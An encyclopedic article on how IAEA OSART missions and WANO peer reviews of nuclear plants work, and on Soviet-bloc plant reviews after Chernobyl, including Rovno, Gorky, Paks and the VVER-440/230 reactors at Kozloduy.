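# Foreign safety reviews of nuclear plants in the Soviet bloc, Russia, China and other non-Western states

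## How foreign safety reviews of nuclear plants work

In a foreign safety review, experts from other countries visit a nuclear plant and examine how safely its staff run it. The plant's government or operating company invites them. They stay for two to three weeks and leave a list of weaknesses, which the host may or may not correct. Two organisations arrange most of these visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, sent its first operational safety team in 1983. Plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident. Hosts have included the Soviet Union and its allies, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Iran, so the teams often included experts from countries that the host regarded as rivals.

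The reactor in a nuclear plant splits uranium atoms in a controlled chain reaction, and the plant turns the heat into electricity. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reaction stops, so if cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and radioactive material may escape. The operator, a company or state enterprise, runs the plant and has prime responsibility for its safety under the IAEA's safety standards. The regulator, a state body, licenses and inspects the plant and can order the operator to make changes or shut down.

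Two Soviet reactor types come up repeatedly in these reviews. In a VVER (WWER in IAEA documents), ordinary water under high pressure both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so a loss of water tends to weaken the reaction. In an RBMK, the type at Chernobyl, graphite blocks slow the neutrons while water boils in separate tubes around the fuel. The graphite keeps slowing neutrons when the water boils away, which could raise the power in the design in use in 1986. The first-generation VVER-440/230 lacked a full containment, the sealed structure meant to hold in a radioactive release.

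Safety reviewers come to a plant only by invitation and can order nothing, whereas a regulator's inspectors enter by legal right and check the plant against national law. The IAEA also sends safeguards inspectors, but they check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons, under an agreement the state has signed, and do not check the upkeep of equipment such as cooling pumps. The IAEA reviews regulators too, again by invitation, through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), whose forerunner began in 1989. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), a paper for a European research project, reports that there had been relatively few of these missions, including visits to the Swiss and Finnish regulators.

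### An OSART mission, step by step

The IAEA calls its plant review an OSART mission, after the Operational Safety Review Team that carries it out. The agency created the programme in 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. The current rules are in the second revision of the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines*, which replaced the 2015 edition in November 2022. Earlier missions followed older versions, and the rules on publication in particular have changed.

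A mission takes place only if the host requests it. The operator applies through its regulator or another government body, and the letter should reach the IAEA 18 to 24 months before the proposed date. The letter specifies the plant, the period and, if the host has decided it, the scope. A government with a dozen plants can therefore choose which one the foreign reviewers see and in which year.

About 12 to 18 months before the mission, the IAEA's team leader and deputy spend three days at the plant to agree the scope and explain the method. They train the plant's staff in the techniques the reviewers will use, and the IAEA offers the host places on missions elsewhere so that its staff can observe a review before their own. The visit also covers funding. The operator, plant or regulator must confirm that it will pay for the review, though some missions can draw on an IAEA assistance fund,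 according to the IAEA's brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*.

The scope comes from a menu of fourteen areas. Ten are standard:

- leadership and management for safety
- training and qualification
- operations
- maintenance
- technical support
- operating experience feedback, which means learning from past events
- radiation protection
- chemistry
- emergency preparedness and response
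- accident management

The other four areas cover special situations, such as commissioning or extending a plant's life. The IAEA regards the ten standard areas as belonging together but lets the host tailor the list, so the host also has a say in the scope. The reviews do not cover security. No area is devoted to the reactor's design, so a plant with a weak design can earn a good report on its management.

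The plant then assesses itself against the IAEA's standards and compiles an advance information package in English on its organisation, practices and performance data. It must send this out at least a month before the mission, so it shapes what the reviewers know when they arrive. The plant can also use the package to declare a weakness and present an action plan. If the team accepts the diagnosis and finds the plan reasonable, the report lists the weakness as a "self-identified issue", and the plant gets credit for finding it.

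Meanwhile the IAEA recruits the team. The leader and deputy are always IAEA staff. The IAEA allows up to 16 outside reviewers and up to three observers from plants that expect their own mission. A diagram in the same brochure gives 10 to 13 as the usual number of reviewers. Reviewers should have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, including five in a supervisory or managerial post in the area they review. Nobody from the host country may join. The plant handles the access papers, so reviewers cannot enter without the host's clearance.

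The host appoints an employee with broad knowledge of the plant, called the "host plant peer", to sit with the review team throughout its visit. The peer attends the team's daily meetings and speaks up when the team's information looks incomplete or wrong. The 2015 edition of the guidelines, published as the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2016), stated that the peer "is not a part of the IAEA review team". The 2022 edition omits that sentence from the matching list of duties. Under both editions, the host learns of the team's doubts on the day they arise, and no rule excludes the host from any of the daily meetings.

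The mission lasts about three weeks, and travel, meetings and drafting take up much of that time. In the IAEA's typical timetable, the team holds an entrance meeting and tours the plant on the first Monday, then spends nine working days on the review itself. Reviewers read procedures and records, interview staff and watch people work. According to the IAEA, they generally spend more than half of the review period in the field. At four in the afternoon each reviewer goes through the day's facts with a counterpart, the manager responsible for that area at the plant, and at five the team meets. The team leader briefs the plant manager every day, so management should have heard every criticism before the final meeting.

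The host has some say over what the reviewers see and record. Reviewers arrange interviews with the counterpart in advance. They ask the counterpart to take photographs, and they follow the plant's security restrictions on photography. The IAEA tells them that interviews are not for collecting "personal opinion or complaints", and that they should not provoke or criticise senior management. They do not record names. A worker could still raise a safety grievance, but the method does little to encourage this.

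The plant also has more than a year to get ready. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), an industry working group's guideline for new units, advises management to set up a dedicated preparation team about 18 months ahead and to put each counterpart through practice challenge sessions. Much of the safety benefit may come in this period, since staff find and fix problems before the reviewers arrive. But the preparation also means that reviewers see the plant at its best. The IAEA partly offsets this by expecting the host to keep to its normal work schedule and by allowing for observation at night and at weekends in its code of conduct.

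### From observed facts to a recommendation

The IAEA requires reviewers to follow fixed steps from facts to a finding rather than simply write down an opinion. An invented example shows how this works.

Suppose a reviewer in technical support walks through the building that houses the emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling pumps when the grid fails. She sees an untagged hose clamped across a drain line. It looks like a temporary modification, a short-term change to the equipment that the plant should register and later remove. The plant's register lists 14 of these, but she and her counterpart count 17 in two buildings. Five of the 14 are past their removal date, and nobody has signed an extension. A shift supervisor she interviews cannot say whether any of them affects the diesels. The plant's own procedure requires a monthly check of the register, but the last recorded check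 was five months ago.

At the four o'clock meeting, the counterpart produces a valid work permit for one of the three unlisted items. She strikes out that item, leaving two. He accepts the other facts.

She now groups the facts by theme and states their common weakness in one sentence, which the IAEA calls the fundamental overall problem: "The plant does not keep effective control of its temporary modifications." She supports it with the agreed facts, at least one of which must come from actual performance, because a gap in a procedure is not enough. She then adds a sentence on the safety consequence: in an emergency, operators could rely on equipment that is not in the state they believe it to be. She recommends what the plant should achieve ("The plant should keep effective control of its temporary modifications") and leaves the method to the plant. Finally, she cites the standard, here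 the IAEA requirement that an operator "establish and implement a programme to manage modifications". She can make a finding only if an IAEA safety standard or, for workers' safety, a text of the International Labour Office supports it.

This would be a recommendation because the plant falls short of a standard. If the register had been complete and up to date but slow to search, the team might have made a suggestion, which describes a possible improvement where the plant already meets the standard. The report says a plant "should" act on a recommendation and "should consider" a suggestion. A third kind of finding, the good practice, is a proven method that is much better than what the reviewers have seen elsewhere and worth copying at other plants. The host usually points these out to the team. The report uses the softer labels "encouragement" and "good performance" for smaller matters.

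It is less clear how much the host can change a finding. One item on the checklist is whether the counterpart has agreed to the facts, and the team and the host must agree on the Technical Notes, the working text that the plant manager receives before the final meeting. But the IAEA makes the team responsible for the conclusions and tells reviewers not to back down if they meet inappropriate defensiveness. On paper, then, a counterpart can dispute the facts but cannot veto the conclusion. That distinction may be hard to maintain during three weeks of negotiation over wording.

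### The report, the 90-day rule and the return visit

At the end of a mission, the IAEA issues a press release on the results if the host government asks for one, and drafts it with the host. The host must request and organise any press conference. News coverage in the days after a mission therefore tends to rely on a text that the host helped to write.

The team leader later drafts the full report from the Technical Notes, the operator and the regulator comment on the draft, and the IAEA sends the final version to the government through official channels. At first only IAEA staff, the operator and the regulator may read it. After 90 days the IAEA lifts this limit, a step it calls derestriction, unless the responsible person in the host country asks it to keep the report restricted. The rule does not require a reason for the request.

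Derestriction and publication are separate steps. Under the older edition, the IAEA lifted the restriction after 90 days and put the report on its website unless the government indicated otherwise. In the 2022 text, the IAEA encourages the host and the regulator to publish the report and to consent to its posting on the agency's site. On a plain reading, if the host says nothing, the restriction still ends but the IAEA no longer posts the report. The practical difference may be small, since the IAEA notes that many hosts post the reports themselves. The agency publishes good practices immediately after the mission, but it adds weaknesses to its database of results only once it has derestricted the report. It shares that database on request with people in the nuclear industry.

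In its older rules, the IAEA also advised operators not to give their regulator a copy of the Technical Notes if the notes would then become public. It encouraged them to let the regulator read the notes at the plant instead.

The process ends with a follow-up visit, usually 12 to 18 months after the mission. The leader, the deputy and one to four of the original reviewers return for four or five days. Before the visit, the plant writes a response to each finding, giving the root cause and the corrective action. The team then rates each finding as "resolved", "satisfactory progress to date" or "insufficient progress to date". It can also withdraw a finding that no longer applies because circumstances have changed. In the invented case, tagging the hose would not resolve the finding. The plant would have to show why its register had failed and that the failure would not recur. If, for example,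 there are ten or more findings and more than half show insufficient progress, the IAEA recommends that the government invite it back a year later, though the government does not have to.

The IAEA analysed 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018 and judged that plants had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, over 97% of the findings. "Satisfactory progress" includes work that a plant has begun and the team expects it to finish, so the figure doesn't measure completed repairs. The analysis also leaves out hosts that never invited a follow-up.

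### WANO peer reviews

WANO's teams examine much the same things using similar methods, but governments are not involved. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the station invites the team independently of any requirement by the regulator or the state. Wahlström and his co-authors call the station manager the "customer" of the review.

Operators are less free to refuse a review than this suggests. WANO membership is voluntary, but WANO's Peter Prozesky said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past* that every commercial operator belongs, and he credited peer pressure for much of WANO's effect. Members agree to host reviews. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, WANO moved towards a review every four years with a follow-up after two, according to its *Peer Review* page. An operator can still negotiate dates, but refusing all reviews would break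 its obligations to the other operators, which depend on standing in the industry rather than law.

The reviewers come from outside the host's organisation, and many do the same job at other plants. They assess the station against WANO's Performance Objectives and Criteria, which are meant to reflect the best practice in the industry. The IAEA's standards are limited to what its member states have been able to agree on, so in principle a WANO team can criticise a practice that an OSART team would have to accept. The report lists strengths and "areas for improvement". As in an OSART mission, the host assigns a senior employee to work with the team. In its guideline for new units, WANO describes this person as a full-time member of the team who should challenge its conclusions "without defensiveness".

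The greatest difference is who may read the results. WANO has no counterpart to the 90-day rule. Wahlström and colleagues write that review results are always confidential. WANO keeps them on a members-only website, where other operators can learn from them. A regulator sees a report if the operator chooses to share it, within the limits of the membership rules, and the public and neighbouring governments have no right to see it.

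There is a serious argument for keeping WANO's reports secret. Wahlström and colleagues observe that the IAEA's results have often become public in one way or another, and that the prospect of publication "often leads to a quite diplomatic report". If staff know that nobody outside the industry will read the findings, they can talk more freely about what goes wrong, and the plant learns more. Wahlström and colleagues relied on WANO's written material and talks with its staff, and did not compare IAEA and WANO reports on the same plant. Their claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because WANO's reports are not public. They also concede that many people at host plants see the review as one more burden.

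WANO reviews plants only every four years, so it has begun to collect data between reviews. Its chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, said in World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* that more than 400 reactor units supply figures each quarter on about 60 indicators, such as whether maintenance backlogs are growing.

Both the IAEA and WANO can review a new plant before it starts up. The IAEA's Pre-OSART mission normally takes place within six months before the operator first loads fuel, and the government must request it. WANO requires its members to have a pre-startup review, usually one or two months before fuel loading, after the plant has run its systems hot without a nuclear reaction. One of WANO's four regional centres carries out this review and may narrow it if the operator shares the Pre-OSART report. WANO wants any gap that threatens nuclear safety corrected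 before the first chain reaction, but the power to delay startup rests with the national regulator, not with WANO or the IAEA.

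## The Soviet Union and its allies admit foreign reviewers, 1986–1991

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only on 28 April and was slow to tell the IAEA and neighbouring countries. According to *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concern about that delay prompted governments to adopt a convention on early notification. In 1988, however, the Soviet government let an IAEA safety review team (OSART) into one of its nuclear power plants.

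Moscow had agreed to admit IAEA inspectors before Chernobyl, but for safeguards rather than a safety review. In August 1985, NZPA-Reuter reported from Vienna that the Soviet Union would open two civilian plants to the agency (*Soviets to open N-plants*). Agency sources said the IAEA had never before inspected a Soviet nuclear installation. The inspection was to coincide with an international conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Moscow apparently saw diplomatic value in admitting inspectors.

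### The Vienna meeting and the American exchanges

The IAEA and the Soviet Union agreed to hold a meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986 to review the Chernobyl accident. About 500 experts took part, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Valeriy Legasov, a deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, led the Soviet delegation. He described the accident in detail and the steps his country had taken to deal with the consequences and prevent another. According to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, a later survey of aid to Soviet-designed plants, he also said that the Soviet Union sought international cooperation to make its plants safer.

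According to the Soviet account, as summarised in the CIA's *The Soviet Nuclear Power Program After the Chernobyl' Accident* (1987), technicians began a badly run test of the reactor's emergency electricity supply. They switched off the emergency shutdown system and withdrew too many control rods, which absorb neutrons and limit the reaction. That left the reactor unstable. When steam formed uncontrollably in the core, a design flaw let the power surge to 350 times the reactor's rated capacity for a fraction of a second. The fuel channels burst and the core broke apart.

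American experts' analysis of the Soviet figures suggested that the surge may have accelerated when the operators tried to shut the reactor down, which would mean the emergency procedure had made things worse. The delegation had released enough data for outsiders to test its account and add to it, but the data still came from the Soviet Union. The IAEA's safety advisory group produced a 140-page report on the meeting that drew heavily on the Soviet presentations, the Los Angeles Times reported.

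Legasov's closing remarks were less searching. "A similar accident is not possible anywhere in the world," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Another Chernobyl ‘Not Possible,’ Soviets Assert*, though he added that experts everywhere should still check their systems two or three times over. The delegation also brought a photographic display of the clean-up. The IAEA's magazine printed pictures from it that autumn alongside *The Soviet Union and the development of nuclear power* (Petrosyants, 1986), an article by the head of the Soviet state committee for atomic energy. The Vienna meeting served both to disclose technical information and to generate publicity, as did the later plant reviews.

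Contacts with the United States resumed within a year. In March 1987 American safety officials spent two weeks in the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety* reported that they were the first US experts to visit Soviet nuclear facilities in ten years and that three of them went to Chernobyl. On 26 April 1988, the second anniversary of the accident, the two governments signed a memorandum of cooperation on civilian reactor safety. It covered 11 areas, including regulatory practice and the analysis of plants in both countries. US energy officials told GAO that the memorandum let Americans show how they handled safety and let the Soviets decide whether any of it was useful.

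In the summer of 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union began exchanging inspectors. *Final Trip Report on Inspector Exchange with the USSR*, by Callan and Brochman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the American half of the first exchange, which ran from 8 July to 27 August. The two met officials of the Soviet state committee that supervised nuclear safety, first at its Moscow headquarters, then at its regional office in Kiev and its site office at the Zaporozhe plant. Soviet specialists examined American material in return, and working papers listed by the NRC include their comments on the accident analysis for the South Texas plant. Reviewing each other's work may have helped to make foreign reviewers at Soviet plants seem normal, because a proud government accepts criticism more easily when it can also criticise the other side.

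### Rovno, 1988

The first OSART mission to a Soviet plant went to unit 3 at Rovno, in western Ukraine, in 1988. Every host requested its mission and picked the reactor, so the Soviet government must have done the same. Its choice suited its purposes, because of all the Soviet types then producing power on a large scale, Western reviewers would have found this one the most familiar. Rovno 3 was a VVER-1000, the largest and most modern type of VVER. *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World* describes the VVER-1000 as similar to Western plants in its design philosophy.

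An OSART team in those years had 10 to 12 members and a mission cost about $60,000, according to GAO. The report to the host government was confidential, which makes Rovno hard to judge. GAO's list of missions gives the year, the plant and the unit, but not the reviewers' names or criticisms. The IAEA, in *The Annual Report for 1988* (1989), counted six OSART missions to six countries that year and mentioned a report on the general findings of seven missions from 1987 and 1988. If Rovno was one of the seven, other operators could learn from its weaknesses without knowing which plant had them.

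Soviet newspaper readers may have heard more. In 1990 Vyacheslav Romanov, deputy director of the Soviet nuclear industry's information institute, wrote in the IAEA's magazine that local papers reported on press conferences about the results of the agency's missions. His article, *Nuclear power and public opinion*, attached "great importance" to these press conferences but did not say which plants held them or whether anyone at them discussed the missions' criticisms.

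The record also does not show what Rovno's managers did after the review. According to the IAEA's *History of OSART missions*, the agency made follow-up visits a standard part of the programme only in 1989. The Rovno review took place before then, so no one could assume that reviewers would return. By September 1991 the agency had made 11 follow-up visits after 34 missions. GAO concluded that without more follow-up visits the IAEA lacked detailed first-hand knowledge of whether plants had acted on its advice.

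Even a very favorable report would not have settled whether the reactor's design was sound. In the early 1990s, operators at several VVER-1000 plants, including Rovno, found that some control rods did not drop fully into the core. The cause seemed to be fuel assemblies that had changed shape over years of use. An operating review could easily miss this kind of fault.

### The heating plant at Gorky

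The second Soviet invitation concerned an unfinished plant in a much more contentious place. Soviet engineers had designed the AST-500 reactor to produce only hot water for district heating, at 500 megawatts of heat per unit. Hot water loses heat and costs money to pump over long distances, so the plants had to be near the people they served. In *Nuclear district heating in CMEA countries* (the CMEA was the Soviet bloc's economic organisation), Losev, Sigal and Soldatov put the minimum distance at five kilometres from the city limits. Large nuclear power stations had to be about 25 to 100 kilometres from major towns, depending on the towns' population. The first two heating plants were under construction at Gorky, now Nizhny Novgorod, and at Voronezh.

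In June 1987, the CIA predicted that public pressure after Chernobyl would threaten the 20 heating units planned near cities more than almost any other Soviet nuclear project. Two years later, Losev and colleagues acknowledged that public hostility had delayed some nuclear projects and put others in doubt. Moscow had also stopped building combined heat and power plants near Odessa and Minsk because their sites no longer met its stricter safety policy.

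An IAEA team carried out a Pre-OSART mission at Gorky in 1989. Pre-OSART teams reviewed project management, construction quality, equipment, and preparations for training staff and handling emergencies. Residents could learn from such a review whether the builders were working carefully, but good construction management would not address what was presumably their main objection, that the reactor was so close to the city.

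The mission plausibly played a part in the local dispute, but this is only partly documented. Romanov named Gorky among the "hot" spots where sociologists were studying why people opposed nuclear power. The city had one of seven new regional information centres, and the industry interviewed people there. Romanov also wrote that most of the population no longer accepted nuclear experts' arguments, and he recommended independent assessments of projects. A foreign review closely fitted that recommendation, but he did not say that officials had requested the Gorky mission to win over opponents.

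If they had, it failed, because protests stopped both heating plants. In 1994, however, a commission of local scientists considered whether to resume work on a heating plant with the same type of reactor, at a site the IAEA reviewers had not been sent to examine. The commission counted the IAEA's results at Gorky in the plant's favour.

### Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland

The Soviet Union's allies had worked with the IAEA on reactor safety before Chernobyl. In 1984, according to Zyszkowski (1993), the agency opened its computer system to them through a regional project and gave their engineers the most advanced program then available for calculating how water and heat behave in a reactor. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland took part. The engineers modeled accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water, then compared their results with those of Western specialists and with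 experiments at a research institute in Budapest. By the time OSART teams arrived, engineers in some of these countries had been letting foreigners check their work for several years.

Hungary hosted its first OSART mission in 1988, the same year as Rovno. The team reviewed unit 3 at Paks, the country's only nuclear plant. Its four VVER-440 reactors supplied almost half of Hungary's electricity that year, according to the IAEA's annual report. The government could hardly close the plant if public confidence collapsed, so it had a strong reason to find weaknesses early. Hungary invited the IAEA back in 2001 and 2014, and *Paks safety review completed*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports a further mission since then. The later invitations mean more than the first because the governments that made them already knew what a review involved.

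Czechoslovakia went further in 1989 and submitted all four reactors at its Dukovany plant to a single OSART mission, which covered half of the country's eight working reactors. The other four were at Bohunice, and two of those were the first-generation VVER-440/230 model. GAO staff toured Bohunice for their 1991 report and questioned plant officials about the safety of Soviet-designed reactors, which suggests that by then the country was not hiding its weaker plant from foreigners.

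Poland had no working nuclear plant, but around the same time it invited a Pre-OSART team to Żarnowiec, near the Baltic coast, where it was building two VVER-440 reactors. The IAEA still counted both as under construction at the end of 1988. By June 1991, Poland was no longer on GAO's list of countries building or running reactors. The plant never operated, so nobody applied any recommendations the team made for running it.

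East Germany never hosted an OSART mission. Its operating reactors closed in 1990 after unification because they could not meet West German standards.

### The reactors that no OSART team saw

By September 1991 OSART teams had reviewed 13 of the 61 working Soviet-designed reactors in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and Finland, or 21%, compared with 15% worldwide. Only one of the 13, Rovno 3, was in the Soviet Union, which had 42 of the 61 reactors.

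The United States had submitted only 4 of its 111 reactors, also a tiny proportion, so the low Soviet number is not by itself a sign of secrecy. The Soviet Union differed in leaving out its RBMKs, the type that had exploded at Chernobyl. None of the 16 in operation had received an OSART visit, although the CIA estimated in 1987 that this type made up roughly half of Soviet nuclear capacity. An NRC official told GAO that countries could offer their "best" reactors.

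Foreigners had some access to the RBMKs. The Americans visited Chernobyl in 1987, and the IAEA sent a team to the two RBMKs at Ignalina, in Lithuania, under a separate programme that looked for the root causes of particular safety incidents. The Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics also asked a United Nations disaster agency to help them develop and test emergency procedures at a plant of the Chernobyl type. These tasks were narrower than a full OSART review.

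NRC officials thought that safety assistance for the RBMKs would be ineffective because the design was fundamentally weak. The commission's chairman wanted the Soviets to shut the reactors down as quickly as possible and feared that assistance would look like approval to keep them running. Moscow might therefore have expected a damaging verdict if it had offered an RBMK for review. The IAEA's programme on first-generation VVERs, which began in 1990, did bring foreign experts to the older reactors at Kola and Novovoronezh.

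No military reactors, including those that made plutonium for weapons, appear on GAO's lists of missions. The OSART programme was for nuclear power plants, and the IAEA's founding rules require the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve a military purpose. The American entries on the lists are also all civilian.

### Why Moscow invited them

In a June 1987 assessment, before any OSART team had visited the Soviet Union, the CIA argued that Moscow had chosen the IAEA as the forum for calming Western fears about its nuclear programme. It expected the Soviets to keep using the agency to certify that their reactors were safe, "particularly types they hope to export". The choice of plants for review largely supports this reading of Soviet motives, although it came from a rival. Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia were also building VVER-1000s, the type at Rovno, and Soviet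 designers were working on a smaller version of the Gorky heating reactor for allied countries. The RBMK stood only in the Soviet Union, so there was no foreign customer to reassure. The CIA also expected the Soviets to ask the IAEA to endorse their changes to the RBMK, but no OSART mission endorsed them in these years.

The prospect of Western technology and money is a weaker explanation for the admission of reviewers in 1988 and 1989, mainly because of the timing. By the spring of 1987 the Soviet government had spent about $80 million on Western equipment for the Chernobyl clean-up without hosting an OSART mission. The larger offers of help came later. The US energy department signed a $7.6 million contract in 1990 for assistance with running Soviet plants safely, and by 1991 GAO was reporting European pledges of aid. OSART teams brought advice but no equipment. Soviet officials may still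 have hoped that openness would lead to trade or aid, and the CIA expected them to look to the West for radiation monitors and perhaps reactor components. Technical help was a more immediate attraction for the Eastern European governments, which had been getting advanced safety software through the IAEA since 1984.

Glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, made it easier to invite foreign reviewers. In the autumn of 1988 the government set up a council to inform the public about nuclear power, and the newspaper Izvestiya began to carry monthly reports on how the plants were running and what had gone wrong. But openness had limits. The following April, The Press reported in *Nuclear production up* (1989) that the Soviet Union had closed reactors or halted construction in "about 10" cases, and that Semenov, who gave the figure, declined to list them. A policy of openness also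 doesn't explain why the government would commission a confidential report from foreigners.

Opposition at home better explains why the Soviet Union admitted foreign reviewers. The CIA had wrongly forecast only a minor backlash. In December 1987 the authorities abandoned any further nuclear expansion in Armenia after people there objected to a new reactor about 25 miles from the capital, The Spectator (1988) reported. Romanov wrote that the five-year plan had envisaged 41.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity across the country, but only 9 had come into service in its first four years. The government had also revoked a decision to build plants totalling 45 gigawatts. The industry needed someone the public might believe, because people no longer trusted its own scientists. Romanov was writing for the IAEA's magazine and had reason to flatter the agency's missions, but his account of the industry's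 loss of credibility is easier to trust because it went against his own interest.

The balance between these motives probably differed between plants. The request for a review at Rovno is consistent with concern about the country's standing abroad, because the reactor was a modern, exportable type and the request followed two years of diplomacy that began in Vienna. At Gorky the trouble was local and the plant had not yet opened, so Soviet officials had more to gain from persuading residents than from impressing foreign buyers.

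## First-generation Soviet reactors: reviewed, then closed or kept running

Soviet officials could show Rovno 3 to foreigners with some confidence, but not the first-generation VVER-440/230s. In 1991 GAO counted 16 of these older reactors: six in the Soviet Union, four in Bulgaria, four in the former East Germany and two in Czechoslovakia. The four in Germany had closed in 1990, and two of those in the Soviet Union, both in Armenia, had been idle since 1989. IAEA teams visited the other ten in 1991. By the end of 2008 six of the ten had closed for good, the four in Russia were still running, and Armenia had restarted one of its two. The reactors and the review methods were similar enough to allow a fair comparison of what followed from the reviews.

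### What the designers left out

The water that cools a VVER's core circulates in a loop through steam generators, where it gives up its heat. If a pipe in this loop breaks, the plant must replace the lost water quickly. The largest pipes in a VVER-440/230 were 500 millimetres across. According to the IAEA's *Ranking of safety issues for WWER-440 model 230 nuclear power plants* (1992), the Soviet designers of the early 1960s trusted these pipes not to fail and took no special measures against a large break. They designed the plant to cope with a hole only 32 millimetres across. A clean break in one of the largest pipes would open a hole with more than 200 times the area.

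Any one of the six emergency pumps could cope with the small hole, but they delivered only modest amounts of water, at high pressure. Only Kozloduy 3 and 4, in Bulgaria, had an additional system that could inject a large flow at low pressure. The model did have an emergency core cooling system for small leaks, although GAO, drawing on studies by the US energy department, wrote that it had none.

The model had a "confinement" instead of a full containment. This was a group of sealed rooms around the cooling loop, with flaps to relieve pressure and water sprays to condense steam. The rooms leaked heavily, and nobody had fully checked whether the flaps and sprays would work in an accident.

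The third weakness, brittleness of the reactor vessel, grew worse with age. Neutrons escaping from the core strike the steel vessel around it and make the metal brittle, above all at a circular weld level with the fuel. The temperature below which the steel cracks instead of bending was under 0°C in a new vessel, but at some plants it had risen above 150°C. A sudden rush of cold water, which might be needed to cool the fuel, could therefore crack the vessel if the pressure was still high. Operators can reduce the damage by putting dummy elements in the outermost fuel positions, and they can heat the vessel to restore the steel, which is called annealing. In 1992 the IAEA's experts thought nobody had yet sufficiently proved how well annealing worked.

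Finally, equipment that should have been independent stood side by side. The emergency feedwater pumps for two neighbouring reactors shared a turbine hall with the main pumps, and one building held all the pumps that supplied outside cooling water to both reactors. Cables for main and backup systems crossed in the same trays. Each reactor had a single electrical board that distributed battery power to its safety equipment, and a short circuit there could disable all of it. One fire or flood could therefore disable both a system and its backup. Cable fires had already done so twice, at Greifswald in East Germany in 1975 and in Armenia in 1982.

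Neither fire damaged a core, because the steam generators in this model hold a large volume of water. This is the design's main strength, and it can protect the fuel from damage for at least six hours after all other means of removing heat have failed. After the 1982 fire, engineers in Armenia laid a separate network of power cables along a different route, and operators at Kola and Bohunice later did the same. The operators had therefore begun to correct the design before the foreign teams arrived.

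### Ten reactors and 1,300 findings

The governments that ran these reactors asked the IAEA for help, and it set up a programme funded by voluntary contributions. *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World* dates the launch to September 1990, while GAO dates it to March 1990. The programme began work in earnest in February 1991 with a meeting in Vienna to review the reactors' design. An IAEA planning paper expected more than 40 experts from the Soviet Union and other countries to attend. Teams then went to Bohunice in April, Kozloduy in June, Novovoronezh in August and Kola in September.

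This arrangement removed two of the limits on OSART missions. The teams examined the reactors' design as well as how staff ran them, and they visited every VVER-440/230 then in operation, not only those the hosts had picked. The IAEA also published the combined results within months.

The teams and the Vienna meeting recorded about 1,300 shortcomings. In two further meetings, in August and October 1991, experts grouped these into about 100 issues and ranked each by its effect on "defence in depth", the principle that a plant should have successive layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to a radioactive release. The experts first asked how far an issue weakened those layers, and gave more weight to the layers that prevent accidents than to those that limit the consequences. If that did not settle the rank, they considered which safety function the issue affected (controlling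 the power, cooling the fuel or confining radioactive material) and how often the plant would need it. Last, they considered whether the issue could lead to an accident with unacceptable consequences.

| Category | Effect on defence in depth | What the IAEA asked for | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Departure from international practice | Correction alongside more serious issues, where appropriate | 5 |
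| II | Degraded | Action | 32 |
| III | Insufficient | Immediate corrective action | 45 |
| IV | Unacceptable | Immediate action, with compensating measures until the problem is solved | 15 |

The two highest categories contained 60 of the 97 issues. Eleven of the 15 issues in Category IV concerned design, and four of those eleven involved brittle vessels. The remaining four Category IV issues concerned plant operation, including emergency procedures and the physical condition of equipment. A plant could start rewriting its procedures at once, but the IAEA warned that some of the design faults might take years to correct.

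The ranking was less precise than it looks in the table. The experts admitted to some subjectivity, and the agency's own safety advisory group called the line between Categories III and IV "somewhat artificial". The list was generic, so a particular plant might already have solved an issue on it, and the published ranking did not compare plants. It also did not cover earthquakes, which the IAEA handled separately, or fully assess the national regulators.

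The IAEA asked for special operating rules and stopgap measures in all the countries concerned, but it did not tell any government to close a reactor and left the rest to operators and regulators. Niehaus and Lederman (1992), two of the final report's main authors, wrote in the agency's magazine that regulators would need such measures to justify running the reactors for even a short time. The 1992 ranking also pointed to a problem with the more expensive corrections, some of which made sense only if the reactor was going to run for many more years. Paying for them therefore gave a government a reason to keep the plant open.

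In 1992 the IAEA extended the programme to the later VVER-440s, the VVER-1000s and the RBMKs. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Ukraine had each asked for a fuller evaluation of the VVER-1000, the type at Rovno. Between 1986 and 1991, cracks had appeared in 24 VVER-1000 steam generators. By late 1994, according to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, the agency had secured international agreement on the main safety issues for every Soviet type.

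### Kozloduy, from bad report to good

An IAEA OSART team went to the four oldest reactors at Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant in 1990, and a second IAEA mission that year concluded that the plant lacked a sufficient margin against earthquakes. The design programme's team arrived in June 1991 and found the four reactors in poor condition, with two of them shut down, and too few skilled operators. The experts thought that other countries could help most in the short term by lending experienced staff.

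By September 1991 the government was planning to close its two oldest reactors, and an American official told GAO that it had promised to do so, but it repaired them instead. Units 1 and 2 shut on 31 December 2002, more than eleven years after the review, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Western money for safety work arrived after the review and before closure. The IAEA (2002) wrote that foreign funding began in the wake of its 1991 mission. According to a country profile posted by Eurochicago (2011), units 1–4 underwent over 900 modifications between 1991 and 1997, at a cost of about €130 million. A more thorough programme followed, but the operator completed it only on units 3 and 4, which were younger and had better emergency cooling from the start. The plant's managers put their total spending on safety between 1991 and 2006 at more than €700 million.

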